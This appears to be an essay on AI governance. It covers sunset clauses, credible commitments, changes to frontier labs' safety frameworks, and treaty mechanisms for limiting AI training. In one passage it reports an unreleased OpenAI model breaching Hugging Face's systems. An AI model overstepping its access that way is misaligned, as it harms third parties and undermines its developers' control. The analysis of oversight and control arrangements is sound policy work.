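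The three-year override is a sunset clause, and it is much easier to reverse than a ten-year one. If Congress did nothing, states would get their powers back in 2029 or 2030, perhaps three generations of models later rather than ten. Companies that wanted to keep the override would have to persuade Congress to renew it, so they would have a reason to behave well until then.

When states have different laws, researchers can compare the results. If no state can apply its rules for three years, Congress will have evidence about the federal audits but none about state regulation. Companies fairly complain about having to follow many different laws, and one large state's rules can become the national standard. Congress could reduce both problems and keep some of the evidence by letting a few states' laws stay in force during the three years.

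The draft bill also shows how an expiring law can get a long extension without much scrutiny. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the bill would extend until 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Legislators who wanted the AI rules would have to vote for the extension too.

### What expiry dates cost

A company subject to a temporary rule doesn't know whether to pay for a permanent solution. The problem is worst when the solution takes years to build. For example, a data centre owner might install cheap monitoring equipment for a two-year rule, although better equipment would be worth the price if the rule lasted ten years. Short terms also take up legislators' time. Gersen cites a finding that expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs in 1992.

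Each renewal is also a new opportunity for lobbying. Gersen doubts that this makes lobbying more expensive overall, because an interest group will pay less for a law that may soon end. But if AI companies keep getting richer, they will have more influence at each successive renewal. An expiry date makes an outdated AI restriction easier to remove, but it also gives the industry a chance to defeat a good one just by preventing a vote.

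The greatest danger is that a restriction expires when people need it most. Consider again the government that thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous. An expiry date reduced its expected loss from restricting the technology from 48 to 16, compared with 24 from allowing it. But this assumed that the legislature would renew the restriction after bad news. Suppose there is a probability q that it fails to, at the same cost of 200 as when the industry blocks new rules. The expected loss from restricting is then

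16 + 0.2 × 200 × q = 16 + 40q

Restricting the technology is therefore the better choice only if q is below 20 per cent. Section 702 lapsed even though most leaders of both parties had supported it at some point, so a government should not assume that q is close to zero.

A transition period lowers this risk, though it also gives legislators a reason to put off the decision. Legislators could also put the expiry date on a permission instead of a restriction. If a developer's licence to run a powerful model ended after two years, the company would have to justify a new one, and a deadlock would leave the model switched off. This would work only if the developer had not published the model's weights.

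## When should AI commitments be made hard to change?

An easy way out of a rule is useful if the rule was a mistake, but harmful if the rule was right and somebody will later have a strong incentive to abandon it. The harm can occur even if nobody takes the way out, because other people plan on the assumption that somebody will.

### Why would anyone give up an option?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to let his victim go, but fears that the victim will talk to the police. The victim promises to stay silent, but both of them know that he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a crime of his own, so that the kidnapper can expose him if he talks. The victim gives up the option of talking without consequences, and the kidnapper can then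 safely release him. The confession turns the promise into a credible commitment, one that others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it.

Companies do something similar when they accept that others can sue them. Schelling points out that nobody will lend money to a company that can't be sued.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a rational and well-meaning government can choose the best plan in advance and later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the government's best option is then to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. The government would have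 got a better result if it had been unable to pay for defences.

In the calculations of the value of waiting, people changed course because they had learned something. The government on the flood plain changes course only because the houses are now there, without having learned anything new. Flexibility helps people who will want to change their plans because of new information, but it hurts those who will want to change them because of a foreseeable temptation. An AI developer that promises to stop at a dangerous point is likely to have both reasons for changing its plans at once.

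### Two developers and an easy exit

Suppose two developers are each about to train a model that both consider dangerous. In this invented example, each gets a payoff of 60 if both stop and 30 if both continue. If only one continues, it gets 50 and the other gets 10. As in the stag hunt between two countries, each does best by matching the other.

They agree to stop, and either may leave the agreement at any time. Each is sure that it would not resume but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that investors will push the other to do so. Stopping is then worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40, while continuing is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42. Both therefore continue and get 30, although neither intended to leave the agreement.

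Now suppose each developer deposits a large sum with a third party and forfeits the money if it resumes alone. If this lowers each developer's estimate of the chance that the other will quit to 10 per cent, stopping is worth 55 and continuing 48, so both stop. If neither quits, neither loses its deposit. With these numbers, a developer will stop only if it thinks the chance that the other will quit is below a third.

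The deposit only has to prevent either developer from leaving on its own. If tests later showed that the model was safe, both would want to resume, and the third party could return both deposits. A commitment can therefore be hard for one party to break but easy for all parties to change together.

### Can a legislature bind its successors?

A government could hold the deposits or forbid the training, but then the developers would have to trust that the law will last. The traditional view in Britain and the United States is that a legislature cannot entrench an ordinary law, that is, make it harder to change than other laws.

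The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued against this view in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002). Legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, for instance by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay. Posner and Vermeule saw no good reason to forbid a law that, say, only a two-thirds vote could repeal, and thought such laws could make a government's promises more believable.

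John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky, also law professors, replied in 2003 that entrenchment would let a majority keep its policies in force after voters had removed it from office. This is a serious problem for AI policy, because a bare majority that could entrench a ban on superintelligence could also entrench a ban on regulating AI. In the same year, John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport proposed a compromise in which a law that requires a supermajority to repeal should also require one to pass. A party about to lose power could rarely meet that condition, but most supporters of strict AI laws couldn't meet it either.

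The sociologist Paul Starr's *Entrenchment* (2019) examines how laws and institutions become hard to reverse in practice. Often this happens without any special voting rule, because people have arranged their lives around the law. Congress could repeal Social Security, the US public pension system, by an ordinary vote, but workers pay contributions towards their pensions and feel that they have earned them. President Franklin Roosevelt reportedly said that because of those contributions, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program."

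People who want an AI rule to last may do better to give many voters and companies a stake in it than to require a supermajority to repeal it. The drawback is that bad rules also gain supporters, which makes them harder to repeal.

### Fixing a goal, a procedure or a number

A commitment can fix a goal, such as keeping the risk of catastrophe low; a procedure, such as publishing a risk assessment before the board votes on a release; or a number, such as three months between model tests.

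Numerical commitments go out of date fastest. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required tests every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), the company once finished three days late, and it later extended the interval to six months because rushing made the tests worse. It also dropped a rule that testing must leave a sixfold safety margin, because nobody knew how to measure the margin with confidence. Commitments to goals last longer but constrain a company less, since almost any company can claim to be keeping risk low.

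Procedures are better candidates for entrenchment, because they still make sense when the facts change and they can control how the numbers change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that procedural commitments from Anthropic's first policy, such as appointing an officer responsible for it, also appeared in later versions. But a procedure restrains a company only if it gives power to someone who doesn't share the company's temptation. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety group advises on releases, but the chief executive or a person he designates makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

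### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

Anthropic built its first policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company had to have a certain level of safeguards. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic widened the exceptions to its safety commitments over time. In 2023, it would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, though it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. In May 2025, when it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, explaining that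 very few employees could steal a model and that misuse by outsiders was more likely. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise to pause even if rivals did not.

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the last change. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that it was high. The US government had become less interested in safety rules. One company might also be unable to build the strictest safeguards, since protecting a model from the most capable states would probably take government help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

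In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and a risk report every three to six months. It also makes two conditional promises about models that can automate AI research. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant. If all its rivals at that level have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and one of those rivals lacks strong safeguards, which is when the temptation to continue is greatest.

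A promise to match careful rivals could still help the two developers in the example, because each would know how the other would respond. But each would have to see what the other was doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) retained a promise to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards if a model reached the "Critical" level of danger. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The same version stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved it to other company policies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment, partly because of how it treated the level of assurance that safeguards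 must provide.

OpenAI also added a clause about rivals, which Fortune (2025) reports drew criticism. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. Before doing so, it must judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and admit the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If every developer had this clause, none could use it to be the first to lower its safeguards. But one careless developer could allow all the others to lower theirs to just above its own level.

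The promise to stop was tested in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On 7 August it decided that a different model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was holding back its largest planned training run and that new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. It restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later.

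OpenAI therefore slowed down at real expense, and it justified the release by its own safeguards rather than by what rivals were doing. Anthropic argued that its own commitment to scaling safely had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI continued smaller Astra training runs under stricter controls. Astra reached the threshold while the company was still rewriting the framework it had expected to update beforehand. OpenAI had decided for itself, case by case, what was safe enough. It was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September.

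California law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. They may change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so a promise is binding only until the company withdraws it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI publish separate documents on how they meet legal requirements, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may be harder to enforce.

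### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and the main announced changes made it stricter. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and expanded its oversight of models used inside the company, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier. In April 2026 Google DeepMind began assessing some risks before they became critical and raised its security standard against misuse, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains.

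Google DeepMind, however, had less of a commitment to withdraw. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company warned that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections.

### Can a company's structure bind it?

A company can also try to bind itself by giving control to people who don't profit from breaking its promises. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, but it capped their profits and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

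OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He was back within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to replace the chief executive, but if the employees had left, it would have controlled an almost empty company.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned about a quarter of the company and has been able to appoint and remove its directors. OpenAI also agreed that the Foundation's safety committee could stop a release and that directors would consider only the company's mission on safety questions. However, the company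 no longer has a cap on profits.

The nonprofit's control probably survived because officials outside the company could challenge its removal. It is less clear how much that control matters, because almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A supermajority of the other shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic reasoned that it would have less need to experiment later, when the stakes would be higher. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, objected in 2024 that Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority, so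 outsiders could not judge how independent the Trust was.

Under Anthropic's current safety policy, a risk report needs the Trust's approval if the company's case for going ahead depends largely on risks that rivals already create. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself. Version 3.0 went through this kind of process, so the trustees either accepted the end of the promise to pause or objected without preventing it.

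### Learning or broken promises?

On a favourable reading, these changes corrected first rules that the companies had written for a technology they did not understand. Anthropic points out that its policy led it to build better filters against biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Rigid rules can also distort the evidence. If a company must stop for years once it admits that a model has crossed a threshold, the people who assess the model have a strong reason to find that it hasn't.

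On the unfavourable reading, the companies kept their promises only while doing so required little sacrifice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. That belief does damage even if it is unfair. In the example, neither developer stops once each thinks the other is more than one-third likely to quit.

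Kydland and Prescott's distinction suggests asking whether the company could have foreseen its reason for changing the rule, and whether the change saved it time or money.

| Change | Was the reason foreseeable? | Did it save the company time or money? | More likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three | Partly | A little | Learning |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Competition was, ambiguous tests less so | Potentially years of delay | Mostly a broken promise |
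| OpenAI tightens its controls on training | Not in detail | No, it caused delays | Learning |
| OpenAI removes the cap on profits | Yes | It made raising money easier | A broken promise |
| Google DeepMind assesses some risks earlier | Partly | No | Learning |

The timing of Anthropic's change fits both readings. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic could have been avoiding a promise that was about to become burdensome. Or it could have been honest early, rather than keeping the promise and quietly defining the stricter safeguards so that they were easy to meet.

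Internal records would help to separate the two, particularly records of when staff first thought a threshold was near and when they first proposed changing the rule. OpenAI reports in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations began assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company in November 2026. Assessors like these could check such dates if companies let them see the records and publish what they find.

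An act of Congress requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold would be a better test, because it would remove Anthropic's main argument, which is that it can't stop alone. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous training is some evidence that the company means what it says. If Anthropic lobbied to weaken such a law once it was likely to pass, that would be strong evidence for the unfavourable reading.

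### When binding is worth the price

In the example, binding raises each developer's result from 30 to 60. Suppose the pause has a probability s of proving needless, in which case being stuck in it would lower each developer's result by L. The expected result is then 60 − sL with binding and 30 with an easy exit, so binding is better if s is below 30/L. If L is 40, binding is better as long as the chance that the pause is needless is below 75 per cent. If L is 300, that limit falls to 10 per cent.

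The case for making an AI commitment hard to change is strongest when people can foresee a strong temptation to break it, have little left to learn about the rule, and would lose little if it proved wrong. A duty to report serious incidents is a good example. A company that has just had an embarrassing failure will want to hide it, no later discovery is likely to show that hiding it was right, and an unnecessary report does little harm. Protection for employees who raise safety concerns is similar. A limit on computing power is a poor candidate because it goes out of date quickly.

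It is harder to judge whether a promise to pause at a dangerous threshold should be hard to change. The temptation to break it is strong and easy to foresee, but nobody can yet measure the threshold well, and a needless pause could be very expensive. Developers could leave the threshold and the length of the pause open to change but make a binding commitment about who decides. An outside body would judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, and no developer could resume alone, but all of them could agree to resume together. As the tests improved, developers could make the threshold harder to change too, as Anthropic did when it raised the vote needed to override its Trust as the Trust gained power.

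## How have treaties allowed for change, and what could an AI treaty copy?

Developers in one country can rely on a court or a regulator to enforce a binding pause, but countries can bind one another only by treaty. An AI treaty would have to be hard for one country to abandon but still allow changes as the technology develops. Governments have long faced this problem in other fields, and they usually respond by limiting how long they commit themselves.

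Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, studied a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that the typical one has a fixed term, including just over half of the environmental agreements and over 80 per cent of the economic ones. About 70 per cent of the whole sample let a country withdraw, and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend some of its duties without leaving. Only 13 agreements have none of these features, according to *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, a chapter of the same book.

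States seem to choose these clauses deliberately. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) covers a sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. One team judged how uncertain the parties had been about what they would gain, and a separate team recorded the clauses, so that neither could influence the other. About 60 per cent of the agreements involved high uncertainty, and those were more likely to have a fixed term.

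The 1962 International Coffee Agreement divided coffee exports into quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected to grow more coffee and wanted room to expand. A limited term let both groups sign, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos concludes that a fixed term can make a promise more believable, because a government is more likely to keep a promise it can renegotiate in a few years than one it expects to regret. Some treaties are permanent only because they are too vague to require much.

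An escape clause works only if the penalty for using it is neither too small nor too large. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two countries that agree to lower trade barriers without knowing how hard their own industries will later press for protection. If a country can suspend its promises without penalty, it will do so constantly. If the penalty is too large, a government under severe pressure will abandon the whole agreement. Under world trade rules, a country that uses the main escape clause has to compensate its partners or accept equivalent barriers from them. An escape clause also makes a deal easier to reach, since neither side has to fight as hard over terms it can later suspend.

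Countries rarely use their right to leave treaties. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counts 32,021 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 and 1,547 exits, or about one for every 21 ratifications. Many exits were routine, as when a country replaced an old treaty with a revised one. Countries can also use the threat of leaving to bargain. The United States once gave notice that it would leave a convention on airlines' liability, then took the notice back when it got the changes it wanted. Omitting an exit clause doesn't prevent exits. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no such clause, and soon returned.

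Suppose a country thinks a treaty has a 70 per cent chance of bringing it a gain of 10 and a 30 per cent chance of bringing it a loss of 30. If it can never leave, joining is worth 7 − 9 = −2, so it stays out. If it can leave a bad treaty after losing only 5, joining is worth 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, so it joins. But Helfer points out that countries invest less in complying when they fear that their partners will leave. If that fear cut the gain from 10 to 2, joining would be worth 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, and the country would stay out.

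### Changing the numbers and the lists

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can change the limits on chemicals it already covers by an "adjustment", which binds every party without new ratification. Under the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties base adjustments on regular scientific assessments, circulate proposals six months ahead and try to reach consensus. If they can't, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote. At first, the countries in that majority also had to account for at least half of world consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that condition with a requirement for a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose a change on the other. Adjustments normally take effect six months after the official notice, as *Adjustments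 to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* explains.

The procedure worked quickly. In 1987 developed countries agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further rounds in 1995 and 1997. Adding a new group of chemicals takes much longer, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed in October 2016 to control HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. That amendment took effect in January 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

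The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with lists of specific chemicals. As CBW Events notes, any toxic chemical used to cause harm counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on a list. Listing a chemical adds duties to declare it and accept inspections. A single country can defeat an ordinary amendment by voting against it, but technical changes to the lists follow a simpler procedure. If the treaty's executive council recommends a change, it goes through unless a country objects. If one does, all the parties decide, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus.

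In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet nerve agents that were not on the treaty's lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change to the lists that October, according to *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a decision of the OPCW, which runs the treaty. Russia objected, then gave way after making its own proposal, as TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports. The parties adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. They were the first additions since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to Chemistry World. Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* says they came into force on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. The treaty's broad ban had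 always covered Novichoks, so the delay affected only declarations and inspections.

### Ending a treaty or leaving it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Countries such as Italy and West Germany did not want to commit permanently before they had seen how the treaty worked. The parties therefore agreed to an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. Countries without nuclear weapons got new promises on disarmament in return, but they lost the chance to bargain again as another expiry date approached.

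A country can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. No court or council checks that judgement. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of its notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

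New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, had a much stricter end date. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the two governments could extend it only once, by up to five years, which they did in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty ended in February 2026 with no successor ready. The coffee exporters and importers had repeatedly replaced expiring agreements because enough of them still wanted to cooperate. An end date can't make parties want to cooperate, and New START expired when relations between the two governments were very bad.

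The ban on mining in Antarctica, agreed in 1991, is close to the opposite extreme. It has no end date, though people often say that it expires in 2048. Until 2048, the countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs can change the ban only unanimously. From then on, any of them can call a review conference, where lifting the ban would need a majority that included three quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. Three quarters of the current voting countries, including all 26 original ones, would then have to ratify the change. Binding rules on mining would also have to be in force first. If the conference agreed on a change that failed to take effect within three years, any country could leave the agreement. The ban has held so far, but it has not been seriously tested, because mining in Antarctica would be extremely expensive.

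### How quickly would a computing limit go out of date?

The ozone and chemical weapons treaties deal with substances that stay equally harmful from year to year, but a limit on the computing power used to train AI, like the threshold in the EU's AI Act, weakens as algorithms improve. The table shows how much such a limit would weaken in the time each procedure took or takes, again assuming that the computation needed for the same performance falls by a factor of three each year.

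| Procedure | Time | Fall in the computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment to the Montreal Protocol, at its normal pace | 1 year | 3-fold |
| Adding Novichoks to the chemical weapons lists | 20 months | 6-fold |
| Montreal amendment on HFCs, until it took effect | 2.2 years | 11-fold |
| Regular NPT review conference | Every 5 years | 243-fold |
| Montreal amendment on HFCs, until the United States ratified it | 6 years | 729-fold |

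Progress would probably be slower under a treaty that also restricted research, but it can still come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. A safe limit could become far too high within months, so even the Montreal Protocol's notice periods would be too long for AI.

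### Who could change the limits in a draft AI treaty?

The same 2025 paper includes a full draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Countries would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could do smaller runs without approval. They could also keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

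Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s take about a week to carry out 10²² operations, so someone cheating with an unmonitored set of that size would need nearly two years to reach the main limit.

The head of a new technical body could change these limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. This is much faster than any procedure in the older treaties. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The council would start with only the United States and China as members, and each would have a veto.

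This veto protects each country from changes it considers unfair, but it also lets either country weaken the treaty by doing nothing. If China or the United States refused to lower the limit for two years, and research continued at its old pace, developers could legally train models that would have needed nine times the permitted computation when the treaty began. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it protects only against changes that require a decision, and more efficient training methods weaken the limits without one.

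The parties could avoid this by copying the Montreal Protocol's phase-out schedules. The limit could fall by, say, two thirds each year unless both governments agreed to hold it steady, so a veto by either would let the tightening continue. But if the ban on research worked well and algorithms barely improved, the falling limit would soon forbid harmless training, and either government could block a correction. The draft already provides for the technical body to test newly trained models regularly. Those tests could supply the evidence for stopping the schedule, much as scientific assessments do for the ozone treaty.

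The draft handles new methods better than the chemical weapons lists handle new poisons. It would limit monitored training runs to techniques on an approved list, so a new technique would be forbidden until the technical body had examined it, whereas a new nerve agent escapes routine inspection until the parties have listed it. The drawback is that useful inventions would also have to wait for approval. The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, subject to the two vetoes.

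Countries outside the executive council would have little say in amendments. The council would send each proposal and its reasons to all parties, but only the council's members would have to agree for an amendment to take effect. Two governments could therefore rewrite the main duties of every other country. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country must accept adjustments but is bound only by the amendments it ratifies. The draft allows more countries to join the council, and India or the European Union might well insist on a seat before signing, but each new member with a veto would make deadlock more likely. The Montreal rule, which requires a majority in each of two groups, could include many countries without giving each one a veto.

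### Leaving or ending the draft treaty

A country could leave the draft treaty for the same kind of reason that allows withdrawal from the NPT, but it would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three. It would also have to hand over or disable its large sets of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later worked towards superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge they found no withdrawal clause this demanding in earlier treaties.

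If a country left the treaty but kept its data centres, its rivals would have almost no time to respond before its first forbidden training run. At the speed implied by the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about a day. North Korea needed almost four years to go from announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to its first nuclear test.

But leaving on these terms is such a heavy burden that the right to leave would do little to persuade hesitant countries to join. Smaller countries might sign anyway, because the parties would also deny chips to countries that stayed outside. The rule is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because it is hard to see who could make either of them give up its chips if it decided to leave. The draft's notes mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each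 country permanently disable the other's chips, or data centres located in third countries, which could seize them. A government that feared a false accusation might refuse to give its rival such a switch.

The draft treaty has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with a several-year record of solving alignment problems and strong protection against misuse. These conditions appear in their discussion, not in the treaty's articles. As written, the restrictions would last until the United States and China agreed to end them.

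The Antarctic ban suggests a way to put such conditions into the text. The parties could agree that the halt continues until binding safety rules for superintelligence are in force. The treaty could then never lapse by accident, as New START did, and everyone would know what was needed before development could resume. Negotiators should not copy the requirement that all 26 original countries ratify the change, because one country that benefited from the halt or distrusted the new safety rules could then make the halt permanent.

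If Koremenos is right about other treaties, a fixed term would suit the uncertainty about AI. But when an AI treaty expires, each side may rush to train a stronger model before the other does, whereas coffee exporters whose agreement expires sell more coffee for a while and can negotiate again. The NPT's approach is safer because its parties had to decide at a set date how to continue. An AI treaty could require such a decision after three or five years and keep its limits in force until the parties decide.

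### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already negotiated one treaty on AI, and it is nearly the opposite of the draft. The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention commits its parties to principles such as transparency, accountability and respect for privacy when they use AI. It does not limit computing power or capability, and it exempts activities that protect national security. Each country chooses how to apply the principles to private companies.

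A country can leave the convention by giving notice, without stating a reason or giving anything up. The notice takes effect after a little over three months. Amendments take effect only after every party has accepted them. This would be a serious flaw in a treaty with numerical limits, but this one sets general principles, which don't go out of date in months. The convention fits the pattern Koremenos observed in human rights treaties, where countries accept permanent duties because those duties leave them free to decide what to do.

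One article requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, but leaves the decision to each country. The parties also meet in a regular conference, where they could eventually discuss stricter agreements. The draft treaty's appendix also outlines a gradual path, beginning with a joint US-Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and elections. Countries can easily back out of early steps like these, so the steps give rivals little reason to trust each other, but countries also give up little by trying them.

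### Why software is harder to control than chemicals

The Montreal Protocol limits the production of chemicals such as CFCs. A company that secretly makes a tonne of CFCs has to make more the next year to keep supplying its customers, but a company that trains a forbidden AI model has to train it only once. If the model's weights then leaked, inspectors could prevent further training by closing the company's data centre, but people could still use the copies.

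Lowering a limit also has less effect on AI than on CFCs, because existing stocks of CFCs gradually ran out after the parties to the Montreal Protocol ended production. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many had public weights, so the draft restricts only further training of these models and doesn't try to recall them. The longer countries took to agree on a limit, the more such models there would be.

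For the same reason, relaxing a limit is much riskier. Developed countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, in 2005. The parties allowed exemptions for critical uses, and the United States received exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The exemptions weakened the treaty, but they shrank in later years, and the damage was limited by how much pesticide farmers used. A one-year exemption from a limit on AI training would be enough to produce a model that its owner could use indefinitely.

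Escape clauses have the same problem. Rosendorff and Milner assume that a country temporarily raises a trade barrier, pays its penalty and then goes back to cooperating. An AI developer that suspended its duties for six months would come back with a stronger model. A penalty would deter this only if it matched the lasting advantage of having the model, rather than six months' profit. A country that had gained a decisive military advantage might refuse to pay anything.

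Chips are much more like chemicals. A few companies make them in large factories, and each chip can do only a limited amount of work. The draft treaty therefore tracks chips as well as training, and for chips it can borrow more directly from older treaties' rules on declaring stocks and inspecting sites. If someone found a way to build powerful AI with ordinary computers, these rules would be less useful and the treaty would have to rely on watching researchers.

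Countries could still relax an AI treaty reversibly if they controlled where the new models were kept. To test whether a higher limit was safe, the parties could allow one larger training run in a monitored data centre, keep the weights there, and let inspectors from several countries study the model. If it proved dangerous, they could delete it. The draft lets inspectors examine training code and stop a run, but it leaves the weights with the developer and gives the technical body copies on request. A trial would need a stricter rule that nobody could take the weights out of the data centre until the parties had decided what to do with them.
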